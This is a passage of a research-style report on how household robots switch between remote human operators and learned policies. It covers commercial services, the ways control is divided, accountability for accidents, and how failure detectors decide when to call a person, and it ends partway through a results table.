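# Oversight and accountability when household robots switch between remote human operators and learned policies

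## How home robots are shared between a person and a trained policy today

A shared-control household robot does chores such as cleaning, tidying or folding laundry, controlled sometimes by software that has learned the chore from examples and sometimes by a person in another building who sees through the robot's cameras. By late 2026 several companies were selling or renting out such robots, most of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. Control can pass back and forth many times during one chore, and someone in the room may be unable to tell whether the software or the person is moving the arm. This creates problems for oversight, which means making sure a person can notice and correct the robot's mistakes, and for accountability, which means establishing afterwards who or what was in control and who has to answer for any harm.

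This report refers to five parties. The maker builds the robot and usually trains its software. The service company brings the robot into homes, or supports it there, and employs the people who steer it. The remote operator (often just "the operator") watches, advises or steers the robot from outside the home. The customer buys, rents or books it. A bystander is anyone in the home who did not agree to the robot's terms, such as a guest or a child. At present the maker and the service company are often the same firm, but they need not be.

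### The basic terms

A learned policy is a trained neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings into robot movements. Engineers collect many recordings of a task, commonly made by people steering the robot through it, and adjust the network until its output resembles what those people did, without writing rules for actions such as gripping a plate. Alexander Koch, chief executive of the cleaning company Tau Robotics, said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robots first learn to imitate human performance and are then trained with the aim of surpassing it.

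A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that also takes instructions in ordinary language. Anthropic describes such models as pretrained, meaning that they learn from a broad body of data before engineers adapt them to particular jobs. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) list Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind among the developers that build on models of images and text. Not every home robot runs a vision-language-action model. The robot company 1X derives movements from a model that first learned to generate video. Developers using either approach expect broad pretraining to work better than starting afresh for each chore. For hard chores, both kinds of model still need extra training on data from the chore itself.

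Most policies of this kind do not choose one movement at a time. They output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the robot then carries out. In symbols, the policy π takes the observation o at time t (images, joint positions) and the instruction ℓ, and computes

(a_t, a_t+1, …, a_t+H−1) = π(o_t, ℓ)

where each a is one set of motor commands and H is the length of the chunk. If H is 50 and the robot accepts 50 commands a second, a chunk lasts one second. Chunks allow a large network, too slow to run again for every single command, to produce smooth motion. The cost is a brief blindness. If the robot executes the whole chunk before the next computation, a cup that slips in the first tenth of a second changes nothing about the commands for the other nine tenths. Designers can shorten the blind stretch by executing only the first part of each chunk and then recomputing.

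In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance and sees through its sensors. Shared control is any arrangement in which a person and a policy both influence what the robot does during a task. The operator's role can range from pointing at the next spot to vacuum to making arm movements that the robot copies.

### One chore from start to finish

Emptying a dishwasher shows how the pieces fit together. The sequence below is an illustration, not an account of one real visit.

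The customer asks the robot to empty the dishwasher and leaves the kitchen. The policy receives the camera images and the instruction and generates movements in chunks, and the robot pulls out the lower rack, lifts the plates and puts them in a cupboard. This is about as much as current systems can do. Rivière and Denain consider Figure's dishwasher demonstration the most complete. Figure's robot moves glasses, bowls and plates between sink, dishwasher and cabinets, roughly 40 percent slower than a person. It does not handle small cutlery, and Figure has not shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

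Suppose the robot grips a fork in the cutlery basket, the fork catches, and two more attempts fail the same way. Either the robot's software or a human operator now has to recognise that the policy has failed. The software may detect the repeated failure and call for help, or an operator who has been watching all along may step in unasked.

The operator looks at the basket through the robot's cameras and takes control, which is called the takeover. She works the fork loose and lays it in the drawer. The period in which she corrects or replaces the policy's commands is called an intervention, and here it might last ten seconds. Control then returns to the policy, which is called the hand-back. The policy restarts from new images of the kitchen, where the basket has shifted, the arm hangs over an open drawer, and one fork has already been put away.

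If the connection drops while an operator is moving the robot, nobody can finish the movement. This is an ordinary risk. During tests at the home of 1X's founder, the company's robot struggled with the refrigerator door when the Wi-Fi flickered, according to Scholastic. A robot therefore needs a fallback, meaning what it does by itself when neither the policy nor an operator can safely control it. Tau's operators can put a robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor, according to CBS News, but a true fallback has to start without an operator's command, since the command can't reach the robot once the link has failed.

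### The services in late 2026

The commercial services differ most in how long a person holds control. At Tau, an operator accompanies the robot through the whole visit. 1X offers an operator for particular chores. At Weave Robotics, an operator takes over for seconds at a time.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, announced its cleaning service on 29 July 2026 at $30 an hour for selected applicants, ABC7 San Francisco's *You can hire these humanoid robots to clean your home* (2026) reported the next day. The pilot was open to 1,000 households. By early September the company had cleaned more than 50 apartments and condominiums and had a waiting list, according to Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). Two months later it had done a couple of hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San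 Francisco* (2026), which summarizes a reporter's experience as a customer.

Reports of Tau's price differ somewhat. Newsroom America reported $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots or $100 for a single visit. In December, Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, again reported $30 an hour, and added that Tau usually sends two robots and that a person operates each one from a central location with help from AI. The $30 and $60 figures would be consistent if $30 is the hourly rate per robot and a weekly visit lasts an hour.

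How much of the work Tau's policy does is less clear, because the company's founders have described it differently. Koch told ABC7 San Francisco that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid robot. He told CBS News that the robot does not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that people mostly direct this. His cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl later said that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. The policy may have improved between summer and November, or both accounts may be true at once, with the policy moving the vacuum cleaner and a person choosing where. Bed-making and laundry folding clearly still depend on a human operator, who performs the motions while sensors transmit them to the robot to copy.

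Weave Robotics has nearly the opposite arrangement. Its Isaac 0 stands on a fixed base, needs a space of about six feet by five, and folds a load of laundry in 30 to 90 minutes. New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* lists T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops among the items it is said to fold alone, and trousers, underwear and pillowcases among those it needs help with. When it needs help, an operator looks through the head and wrist cameras and straightens the fold, which takes 5 to 10 seconds. Weave opened orders in the Bay Area at $7,999, or $450 a month, and called the machine an early-release prototype. It also promised a successor later in 2026 that would move around the house, tidy up and serve coffee. Folding in one spot is a far narrower job than cleaning an apartment, which probably explains much of why Isaac 0 needs only brief corrections rather than an operator for every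 robot.

1X, a Norwegian-American company, opened pre-orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025. The price was $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). If NEO cannot do a chore, the owner schedules a session with a 1X employee, whom the company calls an expert. The employee controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset, and 1X records the session so that the robot can learn from it (Sandoval, 2026, *Humanoid home robots are on the market*). When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before the launch, it did none of its tasks autonomously.

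More recent evidence on NEO is thin. In July 2026, 1X showed new hands screwing in light bulbs and picking grapes. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, relayed a Wired report that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them live. That same month, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the first robots to reach American homes at the end of 2026, initially controlled by operators. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale and controlled by an operator in a headset. Other autumn coverage still treated NEO as a pre-order, so it is uncertain whether any paying customer had one at home by early December.

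Gatsby, a startup under West Egg Labs, makes the boldest claim, that its robots clean with no live operator. On 14 May 2026 it carried out what Barrientos, in *Gatsby’s Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call*, called the first consumer home cleaning by a humanoid robot in the United States. Gatsby picked the customer at random from a waitlist, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. The service costs $150 for an apartment of any size and operates only in San Francisco.

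"No live operator" could mean that nobody steers the robot, that nobody even watches it, or that someone waits on call and seldom has to act. The difference matters to a customer who wants to know whether a stranger can see the kitchen, or who will stop the robot if it starts to fall. One completed visit also cannot show how often the robot gets stuck, so a buyer would want a success rate and a count of interventions before relying on it. If Gatsby's robots do clean whole apartments alone, they are well ahead of anything Epoch AI's reviewers had found three months earlier.

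### What robots do reliably alone

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain set out to rate robots working without human control, which makes their review the best available check on these companies' claims. They placed each task on a five-step scale: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. None of the six household tasks reached pilot deployment.

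| Household task | Rating, February 2026 | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Success drops on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Robot often fails at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot has done the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot has removed the bag from its bin, closed it and carried it out |
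| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and no test on new plants |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No complete pasta dish or salad |

The strongest reported results are for laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with 99.4 percent success. In a commercial laundry, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months. However, napkins and towels are more uniform than a family's washing. For bedroom tasks, Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from around 104 homes, then showed it putting clothes in baskets and making beds in homes outside the training data.

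Rivière and Denain are most concerned about that last step, which they call transfer. A factory can be arranged around its robots, but people at home buy new pans and move the furniture. For laundry and tidying, they found evidence of transfer to new homes and objects, but they found almost no tests of it for the other four tasks. Even an ordinary variation, such as a nearly full dishwasher instead of a nearly empty one, had not been tested. They were less worried about speed. Household robots took two to ten times as long as a person, but this matters little if the customer is out.

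Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts robots' success on household tasks at only 12 percent. This is compatible with the 95 percent for T-shirts, because a developer that reports on the garments its robot folds best will get a higher number than a test across many chores. The broader test is closer to what a customer buys when booking a general cleaning.

Epoch AI's ratings are ten months old in a fast-moving field, and they leave out vacuuming and mopping, the two jobs Tau says its robot does alone. Those jobs may well be easier than the tasks Epoch AI rated, since moving through space was the most mature ability in the review. A robot can still cross a room with a ten-centimetre error that would make it fail to grasp a glass.

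### Why the companies use operators, and Goldberg's doubts

The most obvious reason to have an operator is to finish the job. With policies at this level, a robot working alone would leave many chores half done, and a person who can step in makes the service reliable enough for a company to charge for it. Operators are also there for safety. Koch told CBS News that Tau's operators watch to keep people and robots from getting too close to each other.

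The companies also want data. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out that chatbots learned from existing text, but no comparable archive records how hard to press on a mop. The companies have to collect that data in homes. Tau is open about offering cheap cleaning in return for using the home as a training ground. That explains why it charges only $30 an hour, which has to go towards an operator's time, transport and the wear on a robot that costs $50,000 to make. Koch expects to phase operators out around 2028 or 2029.

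Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, with 40 years in the field, thinks robots are about another decade away from cleaning homes effectively. When Tau launched, he told ABC7 San Francisco that he would be very surprised if its robots did anything close to a useful job, since even picking objects up off the floor is still hard. He also distrusted the promotional videos, because a viewer cannot tell whether the company sped up the footage, hid a human operator or arranged the room so that the robot would succeed that one time.

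The cleanings since then are some evidence against his first prediction. The MIT Technology Review reporter found the robots slow but thorough, although even the better of two visits ended with dripping taps and knocked-over belongings. But people steered the robots for much of that work, so the results are weak evidence of what the policy could do alone. On that question, Epoch AI's ratings are closer to Goldberg's view than to Koch's timetable.

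His objection about physical safety applies whether a person or a policy controls the robot. He told CBS News that humanoid robots are heavy and they fall, and that one thrashing about while getting up can hit anyone nearby. Its grippers can pinch a person who tries to lift it. He would not want one anywhere near a child. An operator can help by keeping the robot away from people, but only if she sees the child in time and her command reaches the robot before it moves.

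## Choosing how to divide control between operator and policy

The designer of a shared-control robot first has to decide how much of the movement the operator controls. The operator can steer everything, or only advise a robot that steers itself. Between these extremes, the operator and the policy can take turns, or software can combine their commands. A company can also use different arrangements for different chores. Tau appears to do this, since its operators choose where the robot vacuums but perform the motions of making a bed.

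### Steering every movement

Full teleoperation needs no policy, so it works for chores that no robot has learned, and 1X uses it for these. It needs a very good connection throughout the chore. Suppose images take 150 milliseconds to reach the operator, her commands take as long to come back, and the gripper is moving at 10 centimetres a second. The gripper travels 3 centimetres between the camera capturing a glass and the operator's response arriving, plus however far it moves while she reacts. That can be enough to knock the glass over. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of driverless-car companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A household arm moves far more slowly than a car, and an operator can slow it further, but then the chore takes longer and costs more.

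Steering a robot remotely is also hard. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 13 people use a gamepad and a webcam picture to make a real robot arm stack cups and pull a pen out of a cup. When they steered every movement, they succeeded in 34.5 percent of attempts. An expert in the same room as the arm succeeded every time on three other tasks, so practice and a direct view probably help a lot. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to limited viewpoints, delay and the mismatch between a human body and a robot's. They propose letting people decide what the robot should do and leaving millimetre-scale alignment to software.

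Full remote control suits rare or awkward household chores, provided the customer accepts a stranger watching from start to finish. It is hard to offer cheaply because each robot needs its own operator while it works.

### Taking turns

With switching, either the policy or the operator controls the arm at any given time, but not both. Weave's Isaac 0 works this way when an operator straightens a fold and then returns control to the policy.

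Zhou and colleagues tested the simplest rule, in which the operator's command completely replaces the policy's whenever the gamepad signal rises above a tiny threshold. The policy resumes when she lets go of the stick. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a more careful version for two robot arms, each of which copies an arm that the operator moves by hand. To take over one robot arm, the software stops passing on her commands for that arm, verifies the change, and only then starts the planned movement. Her arm on that side moves with the robot's, so she can feel that the software is in control. She keeps steering the other robot arm throughout.

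Switching still needs a connection good enough for full steering, but only for short periods. The operator must understand an unfamiliar scene quickly, and the policy must be able to continue from wherever she leaves the arm. Switching suits household failures that are brief and easy to recognise, like the fork caught in the cutlery basket.

### Blending the two commands

Blending lets both parties control the arm at once:

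executed command = a × human command + (1 − a) × policy command

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the operator has full control, at a = 0 the policy does, and switching is the special case in which a takes only those two values. Zhou and colleagues trace this formulation to Dragan and Srinivasa's *A policy-blending formalism for shared control* (2013), which described shared control as an arbitration function combining the person's command with the autonomous system's. In this field, arbitration means deciding how much weight to give each command.

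Blending works well when the operator's and policy's commands are similar. For example, when an operator reaches roughly towards a mug, the operator supplies the direction and the policy aligns the gripper with the handle. Blending causes problems when the operator and policy follow different plans, even if both plans are sensible.

Suppose a glass stands 20 centimetres straight ahead of the gripper. The operator wants to pass it on the left, so she commands 10 cm/s forward and 10 cm/s to the left. The policy has an equally good route on the right and commands 10 cm/s forward and 10 cm/s to the right. With a = 0.5, and counting right as positive:

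sideways: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (+10) = 0 cm/s

forward: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 cm/s

The gripper goes straight ahead and hits the glass after two seconds, by which time either command alone would have taken it 20 centimetres to the side. If a is raised to 0.7, the gripper drifts left at 4 cm/s and is 8 centimetres off the line when it reaches the glass, so a gripper 10 centimetres wide would still clip a glass 8 centimetres across.

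Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this hazard in their own system, and Sha and colleagues note more generally that blending can produce a motion the policy would never produce. One remedy is to check the blended command against known obstacles before the robot executes it. That works only if the robot has located the glass, and transparent objects are among the hardest for depth cameras to measure.

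Sha and colleagues avoid most of the conflict by giving the software a smaller role. Their "copilot" makes limited corrections to the operator's commands rather than following a route of its own. They tested it with 12 novices and 4 experienced operators on meshing gears, inserting pegs and threading nuts. It raised success at threading nuts by up to 30 percent.

Some commands from the operator and the policy cannot be averaged. For example, a gripper halfway between open and closed drops what it holds. Zhou and colleagues therefore do not blend gripper commands. After the operator opens or closes the gripper on the real arm, the policy cannot reverse that choice for five seconds.

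Delay probably disrupts blending more than switching. Blending combines the operator's command, based on an old image, with a policy command based on a newer one, so the two may refer to different positions of the same mug. The operator also has to get used to a robot that follows only part of her commands. At home, blending suits reaching, grasping and placing in uncluttered spaces, where the operator's and policy's commands serve the same goal but differ in details.

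### Setting the weight from what the person seems to want

A fixed weight gives the operator the same share of control whether her instruction is clear or vague. Many designs instead lower the operator's weight, *a*, as the system becomes more confident about her goal. She steers until the system can tell which object she wants, and then the robot does more of the reaching.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, built such a controller at Amazon. It starts with a list of possible goals, in their experiment six, and gives each the same probability. It then keeps updating those probabilities from the direction in which the operator pushes the joystick and from an eye tracker that records where she looks. If b(g) is the current probability of goal g and n is the number of goals, the remaining uncertainty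 is the entropy

H = −Σ b(g) log b(g)

and the weight is a = H / log n. With six equally likely goals, a = 1 and the operator has full control. If one goal reaches 90 percent and the other five share the rest equally, a falls to about 0.27.

This controller repeatedly plans ten small steps ahead and looks for the path with the lowest penalty, rather than averaging two commands. The penalty gives weight a to straying from the position the operator commands and weight 1 − a to distance from the likely goals. The path must also stay a minimum distance from known obstacles, which is the kind of check needed in the glass example.

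Twenty participants used the controller to pick three items out of a warehouse tote in a set order. They compared it with two existing controllers. The first weights its help by the distance to every candidate item. The second leaves the operator in full control until the gripper comes close to the target item, which is specified in advance, and then finishes the approach alone.

| | Intent-informed | Distance to all items | Known target |
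| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per item | 4.40 s | 24.70 s | 11.22 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 2.37 m | 0.84 m |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 108.1 | 49.8 |

The controller cut retrieval time by 61 percent, path length by 44 percent and joystick input by 60 percent compared with the better baseline, even though that baseline already knew which item to fetch. However, participants did not rate the new controller significantly better than that baseline on control, predictability or workload. Genua and colleagues also did not compare it with plain teleoperation, and they have not yet separated the eye tracker's contribution from the joystick's.

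I expect the method to work less well in a home, where the robot isn't given a list of six goals and tasks such as wiping a table or folding a sheet have no single target position.

Confidence about the goal also doesn't imply competence at reaching it. The system may be certain that the operator wants the wine glass while the policy is still bad at picking up wine glasses, and a low value of a then gives control to the policy even though the operator is better at the task. Another problem arises when two mugs stand side by side. If each has a probability of one half and the other four goals have none, a is only 0.39, and the formula draws the gripper towards the gap between the mugs until the operator's gaze or joystick input favours one of them.

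### Whether blending beats switching

Zhou and colleagues compared switching and blending using a pretrained vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Fourteen people did two tasks in simulation, putting cups on plates and putting objects in drawers, and 13 of them also did both on a real robot arm. Each person tried every task three times under each sharing rule, without knowing which rule was active.

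The study included two kinds of blend. One fixed a at 0.5 whenever the operator touched the stick. The other set a from the angle θ between the two commands:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(6 cos θ))

The operator's weight is close to 0 when the two commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and close to 1 when they are opposed. The weight depends on how much the commands disagree, without any estimate of the operator's goal. This rule would not save the glass in the example above, because those two commands are at right angles.

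| | Policy alone | Operator alone | Switching | Fixed blend | Angle-based blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Time under operator input, real arm | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Workload (0–100), real arm | – | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three methods of sharing control clearly outperformed both the operator alone and the policy alone. Switching had the highest success rate, but the significance tests compared each method only with these baselines, so its lead over the other two methods is only suggestive. In simulation, the fixed blend did no better than teleoperation alone. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one task required the operator to keep pushing directly against the policy, and at equal weights the two commands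 largely cancel.

These results were measured over a connection with a delay of about 15 milliseconds, a tenth of what a remote operator might face. The policy was also nearly useless on these tasks without an operator. On a different simulated benchmark, where the policy alone completed 91 percent of subtasks, the angle-based blend raised completion to 95 percent with operator input on 14 percent of steps.

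Shared control may help professional operators mainly by making them faster. On ten harder simulated tasks, an expert succeeded 98.8 percent of the time when steering alone and 92.6 to 97.4 percent with shared control, but shared control cut the time for successful attempts from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13. A man with quadriplegia and long experience of robot arms finished the real tasks 15.5 percent faster with shared control and succeeded equally often, but he preferred steering everything himself and found that less work.

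This evidence favours switching as the starting point for a home service. Switching did at least as well as blending on real hardware, and it is simpler. It also cannot cause a collision by averaging two safe routes, as blending can.

### Advising a robot that steers itself

An adviser answers a question or suggests a plan, and the policy works out the movements. The clearest working example is remote assistance for driverless cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the company's robotaxis send a question to a human agent when their software cannot resolve a situation. The software can use or reject the agent's advice. Agents do not watch the cars continuously.

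In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 from those abroad. Such delays matter less for advice than for steering, because the car keeps controlling itself and can often wait for an answer. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are designed to enter a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they cannot reach an agent in time.

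Some other companies let remote staff do more. Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to Markey's office. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that operators at Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide can also drive the cars, while Zoox uses a model similar to Waymo's. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, although the company said this had never happened outside training. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

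Advice can still cause a serious error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children, and its software asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Nobody was hit, according to the preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had been right to stop, and although it could reject bad advice, it did not reject this answer.

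The opposite weakness is that an agent who only responds to requests cannot correct a car that doesn't send one. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a Bay Area freeway on 5 November, and that another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic a day later. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. If the software detected no reason to request help, having more agents on call would not have prevented these incidents. Waymo's overall record is still strong. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company counts 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, and that it gives more than half a million rides a week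 on city streets.

California now sets licensing, permit and training standards for both remote drivers and remote advisers (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must also report any driverless car that stops in a traffic lane and needs a remote driver or someone at the scene to move it (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The requirement does not cover a car that gets advice and then drives on, so these reports will not show how much the fleet depends on advisers.

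In a home, an adviser might mark the next patch of floor to vacuum or confirm that a shirt belongs in the laundry. This places few demands on the network and lets one person serve many robots, but it requires a much more capable policy, which has to carry out the advice, recognise when to ask, and stay safe while it waits. Vacuuming may already be suitable because the robot can stop while it waits, but cooking is not, because the robot may be holding a hot pan when it stops to ask.

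### Who is the author of a movement

When a remote operator advises the software, the software controls the movement, but the decision behind it depends partly on the operator. In Austin, the software steered but acted on information a person had supplied. Koopman raises a related objection in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* to Waymo's statement that the vehicle is always in charge of driving. He points out that being in charge does not mean performing every part of the task, so the statement leaves open whether a person performs some of it.

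Switching makes it clearest who was controlling the robot, because at each moment the motors carry out either the operator's command or the policy's. An investigator who knows when an accident happened and how the switch was set at that time knows whose command it was, but she must check each part of the robot separately. In Liang and colleagues' system, the operator may be steering one arm while software moves the other. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the policy may be moving an arm whose gripper the operator closed three seconds earlier.

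A blended command comes from both the operator and the policy, which makes a collision hard to attribute to either. Either command alone would have missed the glass. The robot hit it because it combined the two under a rule that an engineer chose long before the visit. Nobody can tell from the movement alone whether the commands conflicted, because the gripper could go straight ahead whether they were opposed or agreed. Unless the company logs both original commands and the value of the weight a, nobody can work out afterwards what each contributed. Even with that log, at least three parties could be legally at fault: the operator, the maker of the policy, and whoever set the weight.

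## Deciding when the robot calls for a person, and how many people to employ

If the policy and the operator take turns, the designer needs a rule for when an intervention starts. The operator can watch and step in, the robot or the customer can request help, or the company can book a session in advance. This choice largely determines the wage bill because it sets how many robots one person can look after.

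### Who starts the intervention

Tau's operators stay with the robot for the whole visit and can step in whenever they see trouble. The robot therefore needs no failure detector, and a person can catch mistakes that software would probably miss, such as a wool jumper going into a hot wash. But nobody can watch many robots properly at once. *IIFL* (2023), a paper on robot fleets that share a few human supervisors, argues that software has to decide which robot gets help once robots greatly outnumber people.

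If the robot asks for help when it needs it, nobody has to watch while it works well. Weave's short corrections seem to start with such a request. Rivière and Denain report that Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan calls a person in the rare cases when it cannot handle an item. Vulcan can wait harmlessly because it works in an area without people, but a home robot may be blocking a hallway while it waits.

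The customer knows which shirt is delicate and can see the robot from across the room, but she is often out while it works. If a session with a remote operator is booked in advance, as 1X does for chores that NEO can't do, the robot doesn't have to detect when it needs help. The company can also plan its staffing, and the customer knows when a stranger will be looking into her home. But booking only helps with chores that someone already knows the policy can't do.

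A company can combine these triggers. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training many robots at once, either a "floor operator" standing near the robots or a predictive model can request a takeover. A separate remote operator then gets a notification and the relevant camera feed in her headset. In a home, the closest equivalent to a floor operator is the customer, who isn't trained for the job.

### How a robot can tell that it is failing

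One approach is to train several copies of a policy on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point. In familiar scenes the copies output similar movements. In a scene that the recordings don't cover, nothing makes them agree, so disagreement suggests that the policy is out of its depth. For K copies with outputs a_1 to a_K and average output ā,

disagreement = (1/K) Σ ‖a_k − ā‖²

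*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) was an early system in which the robot itself called for help. It called when a situation looked novel or risky, within a limit on how much of the human's time it could use.

Several copies of a large vision-language-action model take a lot of compute to train and run, so newer detectors often draw several action chunks from one policy instead. *SAFE* (2025) reports that drawing ten chunks rather than one still made two policies 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. A wide spread among the chunks can also be misleading, because a policy that can move past a glass equally well on the left or the right will produce very different chunks even when it is in no difficulty. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore check whether the chunks form a few tight groups or scatter widely.

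Another check takes less computation because it uses the chunks of movements that the policy already plans. If the policy plans 50 movements and the robot carries out 5 before the policy plans again, the remaining 45 overlap with the first 45 of the next chunk. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares the two plans where they overlap and treats lasting disagreement as a sign of failure. It averages the disagreement over time because a single change of plan can be reasonable.

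Seligmann and colleagues also look for unfamiliar observations. They run the training data through the policy and record f, the list of internal values just before its output. From these they compute the average μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the values vary together. While the robot works, they compute

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

which measures how far the current values lie from the usual ones, relative to their normal variation. Römer and colleagues use two small networks instead. One has fixed random weights, and they train the other to copy its output on scenes from successful runs. The copy is poor on scenes unlike those, so the copying error measures novelty.

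A policy may clear a table well even when a new tablecloth looks like nothing in its training data. Römer and colleagues therefore raise an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the actions are also uncertain. Seligmann and colleagues raise one when either of their two signals crosses its limit. Requiring both signals causes fewer false alarms but misses more failures than accepting either one.

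The detector in *SAFE* is a small network trained on both successful and failed runs. It reads the policy's internal signals and outputs a failure score. *SAFE* finds that these signals look alike when different tasks fail, so a detector trained on some chores can work on others. This matters in a home, where nobody can collect failures for every chore beforehand.

How people label failed runs affects when the alarm comes. *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run as failure, including the normal beginning. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, attribute alarms that come too early or too late to this labelling. They have people mark the moment when a run goes wrong, but only for the runs where the detector's predictions are least certain, which saves labour. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated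 Latent Probing*, train only on the stretch before the failure, so that the detector learns to recognise what leads to a failure, such as a dropped cup, rather than the failure itself.

### Setting the threshold on past runs

Each of these methods produces a score, and the company has to choose the score at which the robot calls. The usual method, conformal prediction, sets the threshold from past successful runs. Take n such runs, note the highest score each one reached, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

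⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the false-alarm rate that the company will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th score, and four past runs went above it. A new successful run then has at most a 5 percent chance of triggering a call.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) used the same mathematics for an earlier system, KnowNo, in which a language model proposes several next steps for the robot. Calibration discards the unlikely ones. If one step remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose, for example by asking which bowl should go in the microwave.

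The 5 percent guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, and runs in a new customer's kitchen may not. Podolinsky and colleagues found that one standard way of setting thresholds met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71 percent of trials on familiar tasks and in at most 21 percent on unfamiliar ones. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a detector like the one in *SAFE* to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 26.5 percent on tasks outside its calibration data.

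Podolinsky and colleagues look for a detector threshold that limits false alarms and also catches a minimum share of failures before they happen. If no threshold does both, their method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 trials, depending on the target. A company is better off learning this way, before deployment, that its detector isn't good enough than finding out after a month of false calls. When the method did return a threshold, the false-alarm target was met in every trial on familiar tasks and in 40 to 86 percent of trials on unfamiliar ones.

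It would be sensible for an operator to watch the first visits to each new home in full, and for the company to use those runs to check the threshold. A few visits won't provide 99 successful runs of every chore, but they would quickly reveal a false-alarm rate of 26 percent.

### What detectors have achieved

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, split a policy's internal signals into named features that a person can check, such as the gripper being near the bowl. Their detector raises an alarm when the pattern of these features differs from that of successful runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested several detectors, including a simple progress timer that measures how long the gripper has barely moved.

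| Detector and test | Failures caught | False alarms | Timing of the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahmed and colleagues, four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% | Median 10 steps after the failure began |
| Ahmed and colleagues, real robot putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 | Median 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, progress timer, simulated OpenVLA-OFT policy | 88% | 7% | On average at step 133 of 220 |
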